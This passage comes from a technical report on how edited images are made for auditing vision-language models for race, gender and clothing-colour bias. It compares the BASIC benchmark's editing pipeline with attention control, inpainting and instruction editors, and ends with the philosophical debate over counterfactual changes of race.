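Failures probably cluster in scenes that are hard to draw, in which case the true failure rate is higher. Either way, one bad picture in one scene also removes four other scenes that may have been fine. The remaining occupations are the ones that Stable Diffusion XL can draw acceptably for twelve kinds of people in three clothing colours, which may not be typical of occupations in general. Some also overlap, since the list has both "Vet" and "Veterinarian", both "Doctor" and "Physician", and a cleaner, a janitor and a custodian. An analysis that treats the 102 occupations as independent will overstate its precision somewhat.

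The images that pass the filters are a bigger concern. Choi and colleagues drew on *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023), which used the same six racial groups and the same threshold of 0.2 but filtered more heavily. *SocialCounterfactuals* generated 100 candidate sets for each group of captions. It also required a similarity of 0.2 between the pictures within a set, and added a filter for whether CLIP could detect the intended race and gender. Of about 104,000 candidate sets varying race and gender, it kept 7,936.

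They then checked 100 of these race-gender sets by hand. Before the detectability filter, 90.8% of the pictures matched their captions, and after it 97.5% did. About one picture in eleven had therefore passed the 0.2 threshold without showing what its caption described. The score reflects the whole caption, so a picture with the right chessboard and clothes can score well even if most viewers would take the Latino woman in it for a White woman.

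The error rate in BASIC could be lower or higher, since it comes from a newer generator and a different editing method. But Choi and colleagues report no detectability filter, so the threshold of 0.2 is the main protection against a variant that shows the wrong person. They also report no minimum similarity between the pictures of one scene. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023), a dataset of paired pictures and captions, combines the 0.2 threshold for captions with a minimum similarity of 0.7 between the two pictures of a pair. That minimum would miss a moved hand, but it would catch a picture that had become a different scene.

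### Counting the passes through the editor

The three stages leave the pictures of a scene with different editing histories:

| Pictures | Number | Passes through the editor |
|---|---|---|
| Asian man in white (the seed image) | 1 | 0 |
| The other eleven people in white | 11 | 1 |
| Asian man in blue and in red | 2 | 1 |
| The other eleven people in blue and in red | 22 | 2 |

For every person, the blue and red pictures have had one more editing pass than the white picture, at the higher strength and guidance scale. Any change this pass makes to textures, faces or hands will therefore look like an effect of coloured clothes. Comparing blue with red avoids the problem, because both pictures come from the same white one with the same settings.

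The seed image also causes a smaller imbalance between the racial groups. Pictures of Asian people have had 1.17 passes on average, and those of every other group 1.67. The average is 1.50 for men and 1.67 for women, and the difference comes entirely from the Asian pairs. An auditor can test whether the racial imbalance matters without making new pictures by comparing the racial groups among women only, because all the women within each clothing colour have had the same number of passes.

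There is good evidence that editing passes leave traces even when no change is requested. Joseph, Udhayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Multi-granular Image Editing using Diffusion Models*, repeatedly put a picture through the InstructPix2Pix editor with an empty instruction. Noisy artefacts built up, as their examples after 4, 8, 12 and 16 passes show. The artefacts still built up when they left out the diffusion model and only compressed the picture into its latent form and expanded it again, repeatedly. The picture stayed much cleaner when they kept the latent image between passes, which an auditor who needs two passes could also do.

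Newer editors have not solved this. *ACEdit* (2026) presents sequences of 20 edits by FLUX.2 Klein in which four out of every five instructions were to "keep the image as is". The pictures still gradually shifted in colour and lost detail. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes a less visible drift, in which parts of the picture that nobody asked to change move towards the texture and style the generator tends to produce, though each step can look realistic. For several editors, a standard measure of background preservation even improved from one edit to the next, probably because the editor slightly redrew the whole picture each time and the measure picked up less and less of the change.

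These sequences are much longer than BASIC's two passes, so they show what kind of change to expect but not how much. But BASIC's editor, unlike InstructPix2Pix, doesn't receive a clean copy of the picture, so one of its passes may well change more than several InstructPix2Pix passes with an empty instruction.

### The null edit as a remedy

A null edit runs the editor on a picture with a prompt that describes the attributes the picture already has. For BASIC, the auditor would first run a null edit on the seed image at strength 0.7, with "Asian man" still in the prompt, and remake the Asian man's blue and red pictures from the result. The auditor would then put each of the 12 white pictures through the third stage again, at strength 0.8 and guidance scale 11, with a prompt for white clothes. All 36 pictures would then have had two passes at the same settings.

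This takes 15 more edits per scene (one for the seed image, 12 in white and the two remade pictures), or 7,650 for the 510 scenes in the benchmark, on top of the 17,850 edits that went into them. The auditor should keep the original white pictures too, because they make it possible to divide the measured difference into two parts:

$$\text{blue} - \text{white} = (\text{blue} - \text{white}_{\text{null}}) + (\text{white}_{\text{null}} - \text{white})$$

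Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses the word "skilled" for 40% of the people in the original white pictures, 46% in the null-edited white pictures and 50% in the blue ones. Comparing the blue pictures with the original white ones gives a gap of ten points. Six of these points come from the extra editing pass, and the other four are associated with the colour.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measures how much a null edit changes a model's answers. To test whether models mention the objects that affect their answers, the researchers removed an object from a photograph and compared the answers before and after. As a control, they ran the same editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, on 500 items with an instruction to preserve the picture. The model under test, Qwen3.5-9B, was asked whether a sentence followed from the picture,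 contradicted it or did neither.

| When the model answered | Edit | Average shift in probabilities | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before explaining | Null edit | 0.035 | 3.6% |
| Before explaining | Object removed | 0.096 | 9.4% |
| After reasoning | Null edit | 0.079 | 8.0% |
| After reasoning | Object removed | 0.138 | 13.8% |

The shift runs from 0, for identical probabilities, to 1. Removing an object clearly has a larger effect than the editor alone, as the researchers conclude. But the null edit produced more than a third of the full shift when the model answered first, and more than half when it reasoned first. Part of the larger figure may come from the reasoning, since a tiny change in the picture can change the wording and then the answer.

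These numbers count changes in every direction, so they don't translate directly into a bias score. Changes in opposite directions cancel out when an auditor averages over a group. An extra pass biases the average only if it shifts answers mostly in one direction, for instance because smoother skin makes people look younger. The null edit can reveal this too, if the auditor looks at the average change in the score as well as how many answers changed.

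A null edit also has limits as a control. At a strength of 0.8 it redraws the face, so a single null-edited picture can differ from its original by chance. The comparison therefore needs many scenes. The blue edit may also disturb more of the scene than the null edit does, because a prompt for white clothes matches what remains of the original white clothing and a prompt for blue does not. And if the generator tends to draw darker rooms or more denim whenever a prompt contains "blue", comparing with the null edit will not remove that effect, because the word itself causes it.

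The auditor could also make all the variants directly from the seed image, changing race, gender and colour together at a strength of 0.8. Every picture would then have had one pass, and only the Asian man in white would need a null edit. This would take just 36 edits per scene, one more than BASIC used. The drawback is that a woman in blue would no longer start from the picture of the same woman in white, but little of her face survives the second pass in BASIC anyway.

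The comparison of blue with red is more informative for the published results, because the extra pass cannot explain the difference between them. All eight models in the study described people in blue as less competent than people in red.

### Negative prompts that work against the colour

To keep the clothes white in the seed image and the race and gender edits, Choi and colleagues included "colored clothes" and "any color except white" in the negative prompt. For the blue pictures, they changed the second phrase to "any color except blue" but, according to the appendix, kept the first. The main prompt therefore specified blue clothes while the negative prompt discouraged coloured clothes, including blue ones.

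The second phrase helps only if the text encoder handles "except" correctly, which is doubtful. Stable Diffusion XL encodes its prompts with two CLIP-type text encoders. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models typically fail to handle negation, and gives the example of a search for a blue shirt "with no logos". *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that image generators with the original CLIP encoder often have the same weakness, and that they handle negation better when that encoder is replaced with one trained on it. "Except" is a less common way to negate than "no", so there is little reason to expect the encoders to do better with it. Both phrases therefore probably steer the image away from the colour that the main prompt requests.

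This may partly explain why the clothes needed such a high strength and guidance scale. If so, better wording would allow a lower strength, which would preserve more of the pose and the face. To test this, an auditor could take fifty of the white pictures, put "white clothes" in the negative prompt instead of the two phrases, and see whether the clothes turn blue at a strength of 0.7.

The phrasing for red is the same except for the colour name. The problem therefore affects blue and red similarly, and harms a comparison between them less than a comparison of either with white.

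### What the colour averages show

As a check on the colour edits, Choi and colleagues report the average red, green and blue values of the pictures. The pictures with blue clothing have less red and green than those with white clothing, but no more blue. This is expected, because a screen makes white from full red, green and blue light. A white shirt already contains as much blue as the screen can show, so turning it blue means reducing the red and green.

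The blue pictures are therefore also darker. The usual formula for brightness, applied to light intensity, weights green at about 72%, red at 21% and blue at 7%, so pure red is about a fifth as bright as white and pure blue less than a tenth. Real clothes are much less extreme, but saturated blue clothes will usually be darker than red ones, and both darker than white. Even the comparison of blue with red, which the extra pass doesn't affect, may include a difference in brightness.

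Choi and colleagues acknowledge that brightness, facial expression and posture may still influence their results. Adding a version in grey clothes as dark as the blue ones would help separate the effect of colour from that of brightness.

The averages also don't show where the colour is. A blue shirt in front of a grey wall can have the same averages as a paler shirt in a room with a blue tint. The paper's wording reflects this ambiguity, since the prompts ask for coloured clothes while the conclusion refers to "image color tones". Separate averages for the clothes, skin and background would show where the colour is, including whether it had spread to the person's face.

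### Pose, identity and perceived race

Choi and colleagues report checking the pictures only with the two filters and the colour averages. They do not report measuring whether the pose stayed the same, comparing the faces in the white and coloured pictures, or asking viewers which race and gender they saw.

The paper doesn't compare the faces, which matters mostly for clothing colour. A race edit has to change the face, but a colour edit shouldn't, and readers cannot tell how similar the woman in blue looks to the woman in white.

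Perceived race needs checking after the second stage and again after the third, because an edit unrelated to race can still alter it. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three recent editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as to show the person as a cleaner or a chief executive, none of which mentioned race or skin. Two vision-language models rated the skin as lighter in 62–71% of the 5,040 results, depending on the editor. The share was 72–75% for portraits of Indian and Black people and 44% for portraits of White people. The apparent race changed in 14% of the edits of Indian people but only 1% of those of White people.

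Human raters reported much less skin lightening than the models did. On a scale where 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin, the three editors averaged 3.18 to 3.22 from human raters and 3.46 to 3.64 from the models on the same sample of 500 pictures. But the human ratings also differed between racial groups in the same direction as the models' ratings, so the unevenness is probably real even if it is smaller than the models' ratings suggest.

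BASIC's colour prompts repeat the person's race, which gives some protection that these portraits lacked. But a label such as "Indian woman" doesn't specify her skin shade. Seo and colleagues reduced unwanted changes of race with one of the editors by adding a description of the person's skin tone, hair and features to the instruction. The improvement was largest for Black and Indian people. An auditor could add such a description to BASIC's prompts.

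If the colour pass did lighten Indian and Black people's skin more than White people's, the racial groups would look more alike in blue and red clothes than in white ones. A vision-language model that reacts to skin tone would then show a smaller racial gap in the coloured pictures, and an auditor might conclude that coloured clothes reduce racial bias. Ruling this out would require viewers to label the white, blue and red pictures of each person separately.

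## Ways to confine the edit to the person

BASIC's editor could redraw every part of a picture, so it preserved the chessboard only as far as the added noise left it intact. Researchers have tried three other methods. Attention control reuses the generator's internal map of which word affects which region. Inpainting redraws only a masked region. An instruction editor receives the clean picture and a written request, such as "change only the face".

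A mask lets the program keep the background identical in every variant, whatever the generator draws inside the masked region. Asking the generator to keep the background doesn't guarantee that it will, so the auditor has to measure how much the background changed in every variant.

### Attention control

At every step, a text-guided diffusion model calculates how strongly each word of the prompt should influence each part of the picture. It does this in its cross-attention layers:

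$$M = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = MV$$

*Q* holds a list of *d* numbers for each location in the noisy picture, and *K* holds a list of the same length for each word. At each location, softmax turns the match between the location's list and each word's list into weights that add up to 1. The table of these weights is the attention map, *M*. *V* holds each word's contribution, and the output at a location is the average of these contributions, weighted by *M*.

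*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) showed that these maps largely determine the layout of the picture. Its method generates two pictures in parallel from the same noise, one for each prompt. At each step it copies *M* from the first picture into the second but takes *V* from the new prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "man" has a weight of 0.7 at a spot on the chess player's cheek. After the prompt changes to "woman", that spot still takes 70% of its content from the same position in the prompt, which now holds "woman".

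Reusing the random seed alone is not enough to preserve an image's structure. When Hertz and colleagues changed "lemon cake" to other kinds of cake with the same seed but without copying the cross-attention maps, the new cakes kept hardly any of the original structure.

Attention control fixes the starting noise and the attention weights, but not the pixels. If "man" has an attention weight of 0.05 on the wall behind the player, changing the word also changes the wall slightly. The text encoder also encodes each word in context, so "player" may affect the image differently after "woman" than after "man".

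The user also has to choose how long to copy the maps. The composition forms in the early steps, so Hertz and colleagues suggest copying the maps only up to a chosen step and then letting the new prompt produce its own. Copying for too long can defeat the edit. When they changed "bicycle" to "car" and copied the maps at every step, the result was still a bicycle. By the same reasoning, changing a man to a woman could keep the man's outline if copying goes on too long, or move the chessboard if copying stops too early.

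The method needs access to the generator's internals, so an auditor cannot use it on a model that a company offers only as a service. It is also designed for images made by the generator. To edit a photograph, the auditor must first find the noise from which the generator would reproduce it.

### Making and filtering SocialCounterfactuals

Howard and colleagues built *SocialCounterfactuals*, an early large image set for bias audits, by extending Prompt-to-Prompt from pairs of pictures to whole sets. Each caption combined one of four openings, such as "A photo of a", with two social attributes and one of 260 occupations. The attributes were six races, two genders and five physical characteristics (skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed). The combinations gave 54,080 captions in 3,120 sets.

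No single amount of copying suits every edit, so for the 100 candidates per set Howard and colleagues drew the share of steps with copied maps at random between 10% and 90%. This produced 5,408,000 pictures, which they then filtered for similarity, for nudity and for whether CLIP could detect the intended attributes:

| Attributes varied | Pictures per set | Candidate sets | After similarity filter | After nudity filter | After attribute filter | Share kept |
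|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 12 | 104,000 | 13,147 | 13,035 | 7,936 | 7.6% |
| Physical characteristic and gender | 10 | 104,000 | 7,254 | 7,149 | 5,052 | 4.9% |
| Physical characteristic and race | 30 | 104,000 | 958 | 932 | 836 | 0.8% |

The final dataset has 170,832 pictures covering 158 of the 260 occupations. Large sets fail more often because one bad picture can disqualify the whole set. But sets of ten did worse than sets of twelve, so physical characteristics are probably harder to draw, or harder for CLIP to match to a caption.

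The attribute filter is stricter about gender than about race. In a race-gender set, CLIP had to recognise the intended gender in all 12 pictures but the intended race in at least nine. A set that passes can therefore include up to three people whom CLIP classified as another race.

Filtering with CLIP also makes it harder to compare CLIP with other models. Howard and colleagues had six models rank the pictures against a neutral caption such as "A construction worker", then measured how over-represented the most favoured group was at the top of each ranking. CLIP and FLAVA had the least skewed rankings. The filters gave CLIP an advantage by removing sets in which CLIP scored any picture as a poor match for its caption. FLAVA had no such direct advantage, so the filtering may not explain CLIP's result.

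### What went wrong in 1,200 pictures

Before applying the attribute filter, Howard and colleagues checked 1,200 pictures by hand, 100 for each combination of race and gender. About one in eleven had an error. In 5.2% of the pictures, they could not tell the person's gender, usually because the person was facing away. Another 2.2% did not show the woman described in the caption, 0.8% did not show the man described, and in 1.0% the person was out of frame or out of focus. They found no errors in race.

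Of the pictures meant to show Middle Eastern women, 12% did not show a woman, compared with 5% for Latina women and 1–4% for women in the other four groups. All the pictures meant to show Middle Eastern men did show men. Without further filtering, a comparison of Middle Eastern men and women would therefore have partly compared men with men, and would probably have understated any gender gap in that group. After the attribute filter, 99% of the pictures of men and 96% of those of women were correct.

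Some of the other problems are changes to the scene, which attention control is supposed to preserve. The prompt "football player" produced American football for White, Black and Latino people but soccer for Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern people. Howard and colleagues suggest that this reflects what "football" means in different countries. Copying attention maps can keep the word "football" affecting the same part of the image, but it doesn't control which sport appears there. An audit could then mistake the effect of a helmet on a model's output for an effect of race.

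In the pictures examined, Stable Diffusion never produced a male midwife or maid. In pictures of barbers and hairdressers, it often gave the requested race to the customer. Farmers had darker skin in every racial group. Because this affects all groups, it may do less harm to comparisons among farmers, but it could distort comparisons between farmers and accountants.

### Redrawing the whole person

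Inpainting programs take a picture, a mask and a prompt, and redraw the area under the mask to follow the prompt. The pixels outside the mask stay exactly the same only if the program pastes the originals back at the end, because compressing the picture into its latent form and expanding it again can alter them slightly, as Joseph and colleagues found.

Lui, Chia and colleagues (2023) carried out an early audit of this kind in *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision*. They used Stable Diffusion XL to generate pictures of chefs, doctors, firefighters, car mechanics and commercial pilots. One program located the person in each picture and another traced the outline, which became the mask. They then redrew the person four times, once each with "Black", "Caucasian", "Asian" and "Indian" added to the prompt. They redrew the person even when the prompt matched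 the original person's race, so that all four variants had the same editing history.

They kept a set only if FairFace, a classifier trained on a racially balanced collection of faces, assigned all four people to the intended groups. This left 24,000 pictures, with 1,200 sets for each occupation. Crowdworkers checked 4,000 of the pictures and saw the intended race in 91.0%, ranging from 86.9% for doctors to 95.5% for mechanics. The crowdworkers found no obvious fault with the person in 85.1%.

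Lui and colleagues then used FLAVA and three versions of CLIP to classify the occupation. With an easy list of ten labels, the models were 92–99% accurate and performed almost equally well on the four groups. With a harder list that paired each occupation with seven related ones, accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower for Black people than for White people, and 3.2 points lower for both East Asian and Indian people.

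The wrong labels were often lower-status jobs. Two CLIP versions labelled Black chefs as line cooks about twice as often as White chefs. There were exceptions, such as one CLIP version that was 12 points more accurate at recognising Indian and East Asian doctors than White doctors.

The mask makes these results harder to interpret because it covers the chef's jacket and the doctor's stethoscope, the main evidence of occupation. The generator redraws them from a prompt that now includes a race. If it draws a less distinctive jacket for Black chefs, a model could classify their occupation less accurately even if race itself had no effect. For each non-White group, Lui and colleagues looked at ten sets in which the model had classified only the White person's occupation correctly. The pictures in most of these sets looked similar, which counts against this explanation, but the sample is small.

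The redrawn person's gender also sometimes changed. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers made a smaller set of images with the gender stated in every prompt. The four models ranked in the same order as before on the fairness measure. This supports the comparison between models more than the exact size of the racial gaps.

### Redrawing only the skin

Masking only visible skin solves the problem of the jacket. In *Pinpoint Counterfactuals*, Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2024) used one network to find the people in a photograph and another to find visible skin. They describe the final mask as the overlap of the two areas. Their formula gives the union instead, but this is presumably a misprint, because the union would mask the whole person. They widened the mask slightly to allow for errors at the edges.

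They then redrew the masked skin with BrushNet, an inpainting model, using the prompt "A photo of a man" or "A photo of a woman". The mask left out hair, clothing and any object in front of the person. They made a male and a female version of each of 606,041 photographs of people from Conceptual Captions, a large collection of captioned web pictures.

The short prompt is sensible because it gives the generator no occupation to associate with a gender. Sirotkin and colleagues also used a new random seed for every edit to make the pictures more varied. This is less suitable for an audit, because the man and the woman made from one photograph then also differ by chance.

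The mask doesn't prevent stereotyped features inside the redrawn area, such as make-up on women and beards on men. The method also gives everyone in a group photograph the same gender, distorts the faces of people lying down, and occasionally adds a digital camera.

To measure realism, Sirotkin and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features a recognition network extracts from two collections of pictures. Lower values mean the collections are more alike. The distance from the real photographs in Conceptual Captions was 17.02 for their pictures, 39.28 for *COCO-Counterfactuals* and 54.86 for *SocialCounterfactuals*.

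The comparison gives their method a large advantage because its pictures are edited copies of the photographs in the reference collection, with most of each picture unchanged, while the other two datasets show different subjects. The scores show that the edited pictures are close to the originals, but not how much of the advantage comes from better editing.

### Should edited pictures give the same bias score as real ones?

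Sirotkin and colleagues also measured the gender bias of one CLIP model on real photographs, their own pictures and *SocialCounterfactuals*. Self-similarity is the average similarity between the model's encodings of pictures from the same group, so a higher value means the encodings are more uniform. Gender recall is the share of each group whose gender the model classifies correctly.

| Pictures | Self-similarity, men | Self-similarity, women | Gap | Recall, men | Recall, women | Gap |
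|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.433 | 0.504 | 0.071 | 78.4% | 92.8% | 14.4 points |
| *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* | 0.525 | 0.592 | 0.067 | 92.3% | 97.2% | 5.0 points |
| *SocialCounterfactuals* | 0.653 | 0.672 | 0.019 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 0.5 points |

The gap in self-similarity is almost the same on the skin-edited pictures as on real ones, but the gap in recall is only about a third as large as on real ones. Sirotkin and colleagues conclude that their pictures reproduce the model's bias more closely than *SocialCounterfactuals* does, which is true for both measures.

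But an audit meant to isolate gender should not aim to match the real photographs, because the men and women in them also differ in clothes and surroundings, and editing is supposed to remove those differences. The recall gap may have shrunk because the edited men and women appear in the same scenes. It may also have shrunk because the generator draws typical faces that are easy to classify, which would explain why recall rose for both groups. The results in the table are consistent with either explanation.

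Redrawing people without changing their gender could show whether the matched scenes or the generator's faces explain most of the reduction in the recall gap. Men redrawn as men would have the generator's faces but keep their original surroundings. If the gap stayed near 14 points on such pictures, the matched scenes would explain most of the reduction. If it fell to about five, the generator's faces would. Sirotkin and colleagues made such null edits, but used them to fine-tune CLIP rather than to measure its bias.

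The fine-tuning results are still useful. Training on pictures in which every person's gender had been changed cut the model's recall for men from 98.6% to 29.5%. Training on pictures redrawn with the same gender only cut it to 95.7%, so redrawing cannot explain the larger drop. Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that CLIP may recognise gender mainly from clothes and context, which the edit leaves unchanged.

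Redrawing only one group in the training photographs lowered recall for men more than redrawing everyone did, although nobody's gender had changed. Recall for men was 98.9% with real photographs of both groups and 95.7% with everyone redrawn. It fell to 92.4% when only the women were redrawn and to 88.1% when only the men were. These results come from fine-tuning a single model, so the differences may partly be chance, but they are another reason to put every variant through the editor.

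### Asking an editor to change only the face

Instruction editors need neither a mask nor a description of the whole scene. They receive the clean picture, so they can preserve details that noise would destroy, but they can also alter any part of it.

Early editors of this type needed a great deal of human checking. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the 2022 editor InstructPix2Pix on photographs from two face collections, CelebA and LFW. The instructions were "turn the woman into a man" and the reverse, with the same two guidance scales throughout. Five people then judged every result, and an edit needed at least three votes to be kept. This left 230 of 720 CelebA edits and 144 of 632 LFW edits.

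In CelebA, the judges rejected 80% of the edits that started from men and 57% of those that started from women. As a result, the surviving pairs contain more people who began as women, and they may over-represent faces that were easy to change. The editor also tended to remove make-up when it turned women into men. Jung and colleagues told the judges to accept these edits because they would otherwise have lost many more pictures. On these pairs, a classifier that reacts to lipstick will seem to react to sex.

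A second group of five people checked the pairs that remained. The sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. On average, blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0% of the CelebA pairs and 93.8% of the LFW pairs.

Newer editors can follow much longer instructions. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro Image, Google's editor, to build FOCUS, a set of images for testing how models judge people's income, education and safety. They started with 48 photographs, eight for each of six occupations (chief executive, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer). From each photograph they made ten variants, a man and a woman from each of five racial groups, which gave 480 pictures.

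Every edit uses the same prompt, with only the name of the target group changed. The instructions are to "Modify ONLY the person's facial appearance", to keep the background, camera angle, posture, clothing, expression, approximate age and lighting, and to avoid caricature. Hairstyle and accessories may change where the new face requires it, so a long-haired woman and a short-haired man made from one photograph would both comply.

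FOCUS avoids BASIC's problem with unequal editing because Chen and colleagues leave the original photographs out of the comparison. All ten variants have been through the editor once, including the one that matches the person's original race and gender. In their checks, most of the change was in the face. But keeping the body fixed can put a woman's face on a man's shoulders, and a model may react to the mismatch.

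They also repeated 12 of the photographs with a second editor, OpenAI's gpt-5-image, using the same instructions. Models then guessed salaries from these pictures. For every occupation where GPT-5 showed a gender gap with both editors, the gap was in the same direction. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus, the direction matched only half the time. With just two photographs per occupation, some disagreement is likely by chance, but the choice of editor may well affect the results.

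### When the instruction asks for more than the attribute

The wording of an instruction can itself introduce differences between images. *GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani et al., 2026) tested whether a person's apparent race affects where a model predicts a photograph was taken. The team used FLUX.2 Klein, an open-weights editor, to insert a person into each of 329 photographs of places. Seven races, two genders and two clothing conditions gave 28 variants per place. The instruction named clothing associated with the person's race in one condition and left the clothing unspecified in the other.

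The prompt includes a reference face and instructions to keep the lighting and background. It also includes the instruction "Make the person pretty" and a request that the person look as if they "belong in the scene". The wording is the same for every group, but the editor may apply it differently, for example with more make-up on women or with clothes that suit the place. The prompt does not fix the person's size or position, so the person may cover a road sign in one variant but not in another.

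Niccoli and colleagues measured how much inserting a person changed the background. The peak signal-to-noise ratio averaged 20.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a large change for a background that was supposed to stay fixed.

They then tested whether the change mattered for their task. They covered the inserted person in each edited picture with a black shape and put the same shape on the original photograph. GeoCLIP, a model built to locate photographs, placed 73.4% of the masked originals and 72.7% of the masked edits within 2,500 kilometres of the correct location. The difference was 1.9 points with grey shapes and 5.8 points with a blur, perhaps because the blurred area still showed some of the person's colours.

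Without masking, GeoCLIP's accuracy fell from 81.9% on the original photographs to 55.3% on the edited ones. Niccoli and colleagues attribute about 8.5 points of this 26.6-point drop to the person blocking part of the view, 0.7 to changes in the background, 9.0 to clothes and other features apart from the face, and 8.4 to the face.

The background changes thus had little effect on GeoCLIP's average accuracy, but this may not hold for other tasks. A slight shift in lighting may make a person look friendlier even if the building behind them is still recognisable. The averages also combine all racial groups, so they do not show whether the background changed more for some groups than for others.

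The same breakdown limits what the drop in accuracy can show about race. The drop comes from comparing pictures with a person to pictures without one, and inserting any person would cause some of it. Differences between the inserted groups are more relevant. Among photographs that GeoCLIP had first placed elsewhere, inserting a Black person moved 37.1% of its predictions to Africa, while inserting a White person moved 16.5% to the countries that Niccoli and colleagues associate with White people. Even this comparison is rough, because the two regions differ in size and in how often GeoCLIP predicts them regardless of who is inserted.

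### Comparing the methods

Studies published in 2026 used both downloadable editors, such as FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-Edit and Step1X-Edit, and hosted ones, such as Gemini 3 Pro Image. InstructPix2Pix and FLUX.2 take the clean picture as a separate input, so they need no editing-strength setting to control how much of it survives. With a downloadable editor, the auditor can still fix the random seed and, in FLUX.2, the guidance scale. For Gemini 3 Pro Image, Chen and colleagues specify the model version and the prompt.

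| Method | Region that can change | Main settings | Reproducibility | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the whole picture (BASIC) | Everything | Strength, guidance scale, random seed | Good if the paper lists every setting | Hands and faces change along with the clothes |
| Attention control | Everything, though the layout tends to stay | Share of steps with copied maps, guidance scale, random seed | Good if the paper lists every setting | The old outline remains, or a word changes its meaning |
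| Inpainting the person | The person and their clothes | Mask, guidance scale, random seed | Good if the masks are also available | Uniform, pose or gender changes with race |
| Inpainting the skin | Visible skin | Mask, guidance scale, random seed | Good if the masks are also available | The new face does not match the hair or clothes |
| Downloadable instruction editor | Everything | Prompt, random seed, often guidance scale | Good if the auditor keeps a copy of the model | Skin becomes lighter, or the edit is too weak |
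| Instruction editor run as a service | Everything | Prompt, model version | Lasts only as long as the company offers that version | Hair or expression changes with the face |

A weak edit, which Seo and colleagues call soft erasure, is easy to miss because the editor still returns a good picture. On a scale from 1 to 5, human raters gave Step1X-Edit an average of 2.97 for carrying out the request, compared with 3.86 for FLUX.2 and 4.12 for Qwen-Image-Edit. Two vision-language models rated the same pictures and gave all three editors higher scores, including 3.90 for Step1X-Edit, so an auditor who relies on such models to check the edits will miss some failures. Seo and colleagues asked for changes of occupation, age or health rather than race or gender, so failure rates in a bias audit may differ.

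The best method depends on the attribute. Ordinary image software can turn a white shirt blue without a generator, by lowering the red and green values inside a mask of the shirt. This keeps every fold and leaves the face untouched. Inpainting would be worse here because it replaces the original shirt with a new one.

Changing race or gender requires a generator, but the auditor can limit the edit by combining an instruction editor with a mask. The editor changes the face, and a program then copies only the masked area into the original photograph, so the background and clothes stay identical. All variants of a photograph should use the same mask, large enough to include any hair that changes. If each variant had its own mask, the redrawn area might be larger in the women's pictures than in the men's, and the seam would fall in a different place.

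## What is varied when race, gender or clothing colour is edited

Chen and colleagues changed only people's faces, while Lui and colleagues redrew the whole person, including clothes, and both describe the result as a change of race. A model's output could change under one of these edits but not the other. To interpret a gap between variants, an auditor has to know which visible features changed and whether changing them amounts to changing race or gender. Statisticians, legal scholars and philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly over job applications and police stops, and much of their argument applies to edited pictures.

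### What each edit changes

An edit of race changes skin tone, facial features and sometimes hair. It varies perceived race, which depends on the generator and the viewer. Neither BASIC nor Chen and colleagues' FOCUS separates skin tone from the other features, although they can have different effects. Lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, cite research in which skin tone explains more economic variation than racial category in Haiti, where most people identify as Afro or Black, while category plays a larger role in Guatemala. A race edit usually changes both skin tone and apparent racial category, so it can't show which one affected a model's output.

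Editing gender changes gender presentation, which viewers read from the face, hair, body and dress together. Choi and colleagues' generator received only words such as "man" and "woman", and the invented people it drew have no biological sex, although the paper says gender was determined "based on biological sex". How much of the presentation changes depends on the method. BASIC's editor could redraw all of it, Chen and colleagues' editor changed mainly the face, and Sirotkin and colleagues' changed only the skin. The same model could therefore show a wider gender gap on one image set than on another only because the women and men look more different in the first set.

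An edit of clothing colour should change only the garment. Choi and colleagues' colour averages can't separate a change in the garment from a change in image tone, the colour of the picture as a whole. The averages also changed surprisingly little. The blue pictures have 5.4% less red and 4.9% less green than the white ones, and the red pictures have 3.1% less green and 2.4% less blue.

If a white shirt with a red value of 230 out of 255 fills a fifth of a picture, and the surroundings average 120, turning the shirt a medium blue with a red value of 60 lowers the picture's average red from 142 to 108. This is a fall of 24%, or of 13 points if the percentages refer to the full scale of 255. BASIC's 5.4% is well below both. Perhaps the clothes fill less of the picture, or many of them turned only faintly blue. An average for the clothes alone would distinguish between these explanations.

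### The objection to changing race alone

Audits of discrimination usually rest on a counterfactual. As *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) puts it, the question is whether someone's treatment would have been worse "had their race and only their race been different". The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this question rests on a mistake about what race is. The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up and New Yorkers start giving him free newspapers and bank loans. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to sex. It has four steps:

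1. Race causes a difference in treatment only if the treatment would have differed had the person's race, and nothing else, been different.
2. This comparison makes sense only if race is separable from everything else, so that an experimenter can change it and leave the other features and their effects as they were. Causal modellers call this assumption modularity.
3. Race and sex are social categories. They consist partly of the expectations, practices and inequalities that connect certain bodies with certain schools, jobs and clothes.
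4. An experimenter who changes the outward signs of race and holds the rest fixed therefore also changes what the fixed features mean. The only way to avoid this is to treat race as nothing more than its signs, a bodily mark like freckles.

If all this is right, no experiment can isolate the effect of race alone.

The argument depends on the third step, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain with an example from religion. Belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of what Catholicism is, not a cause or an effect of it. An analyst who adjusts for that belief to find the effect of "being Catholic" therefore no longer has a clear idea of what is left.

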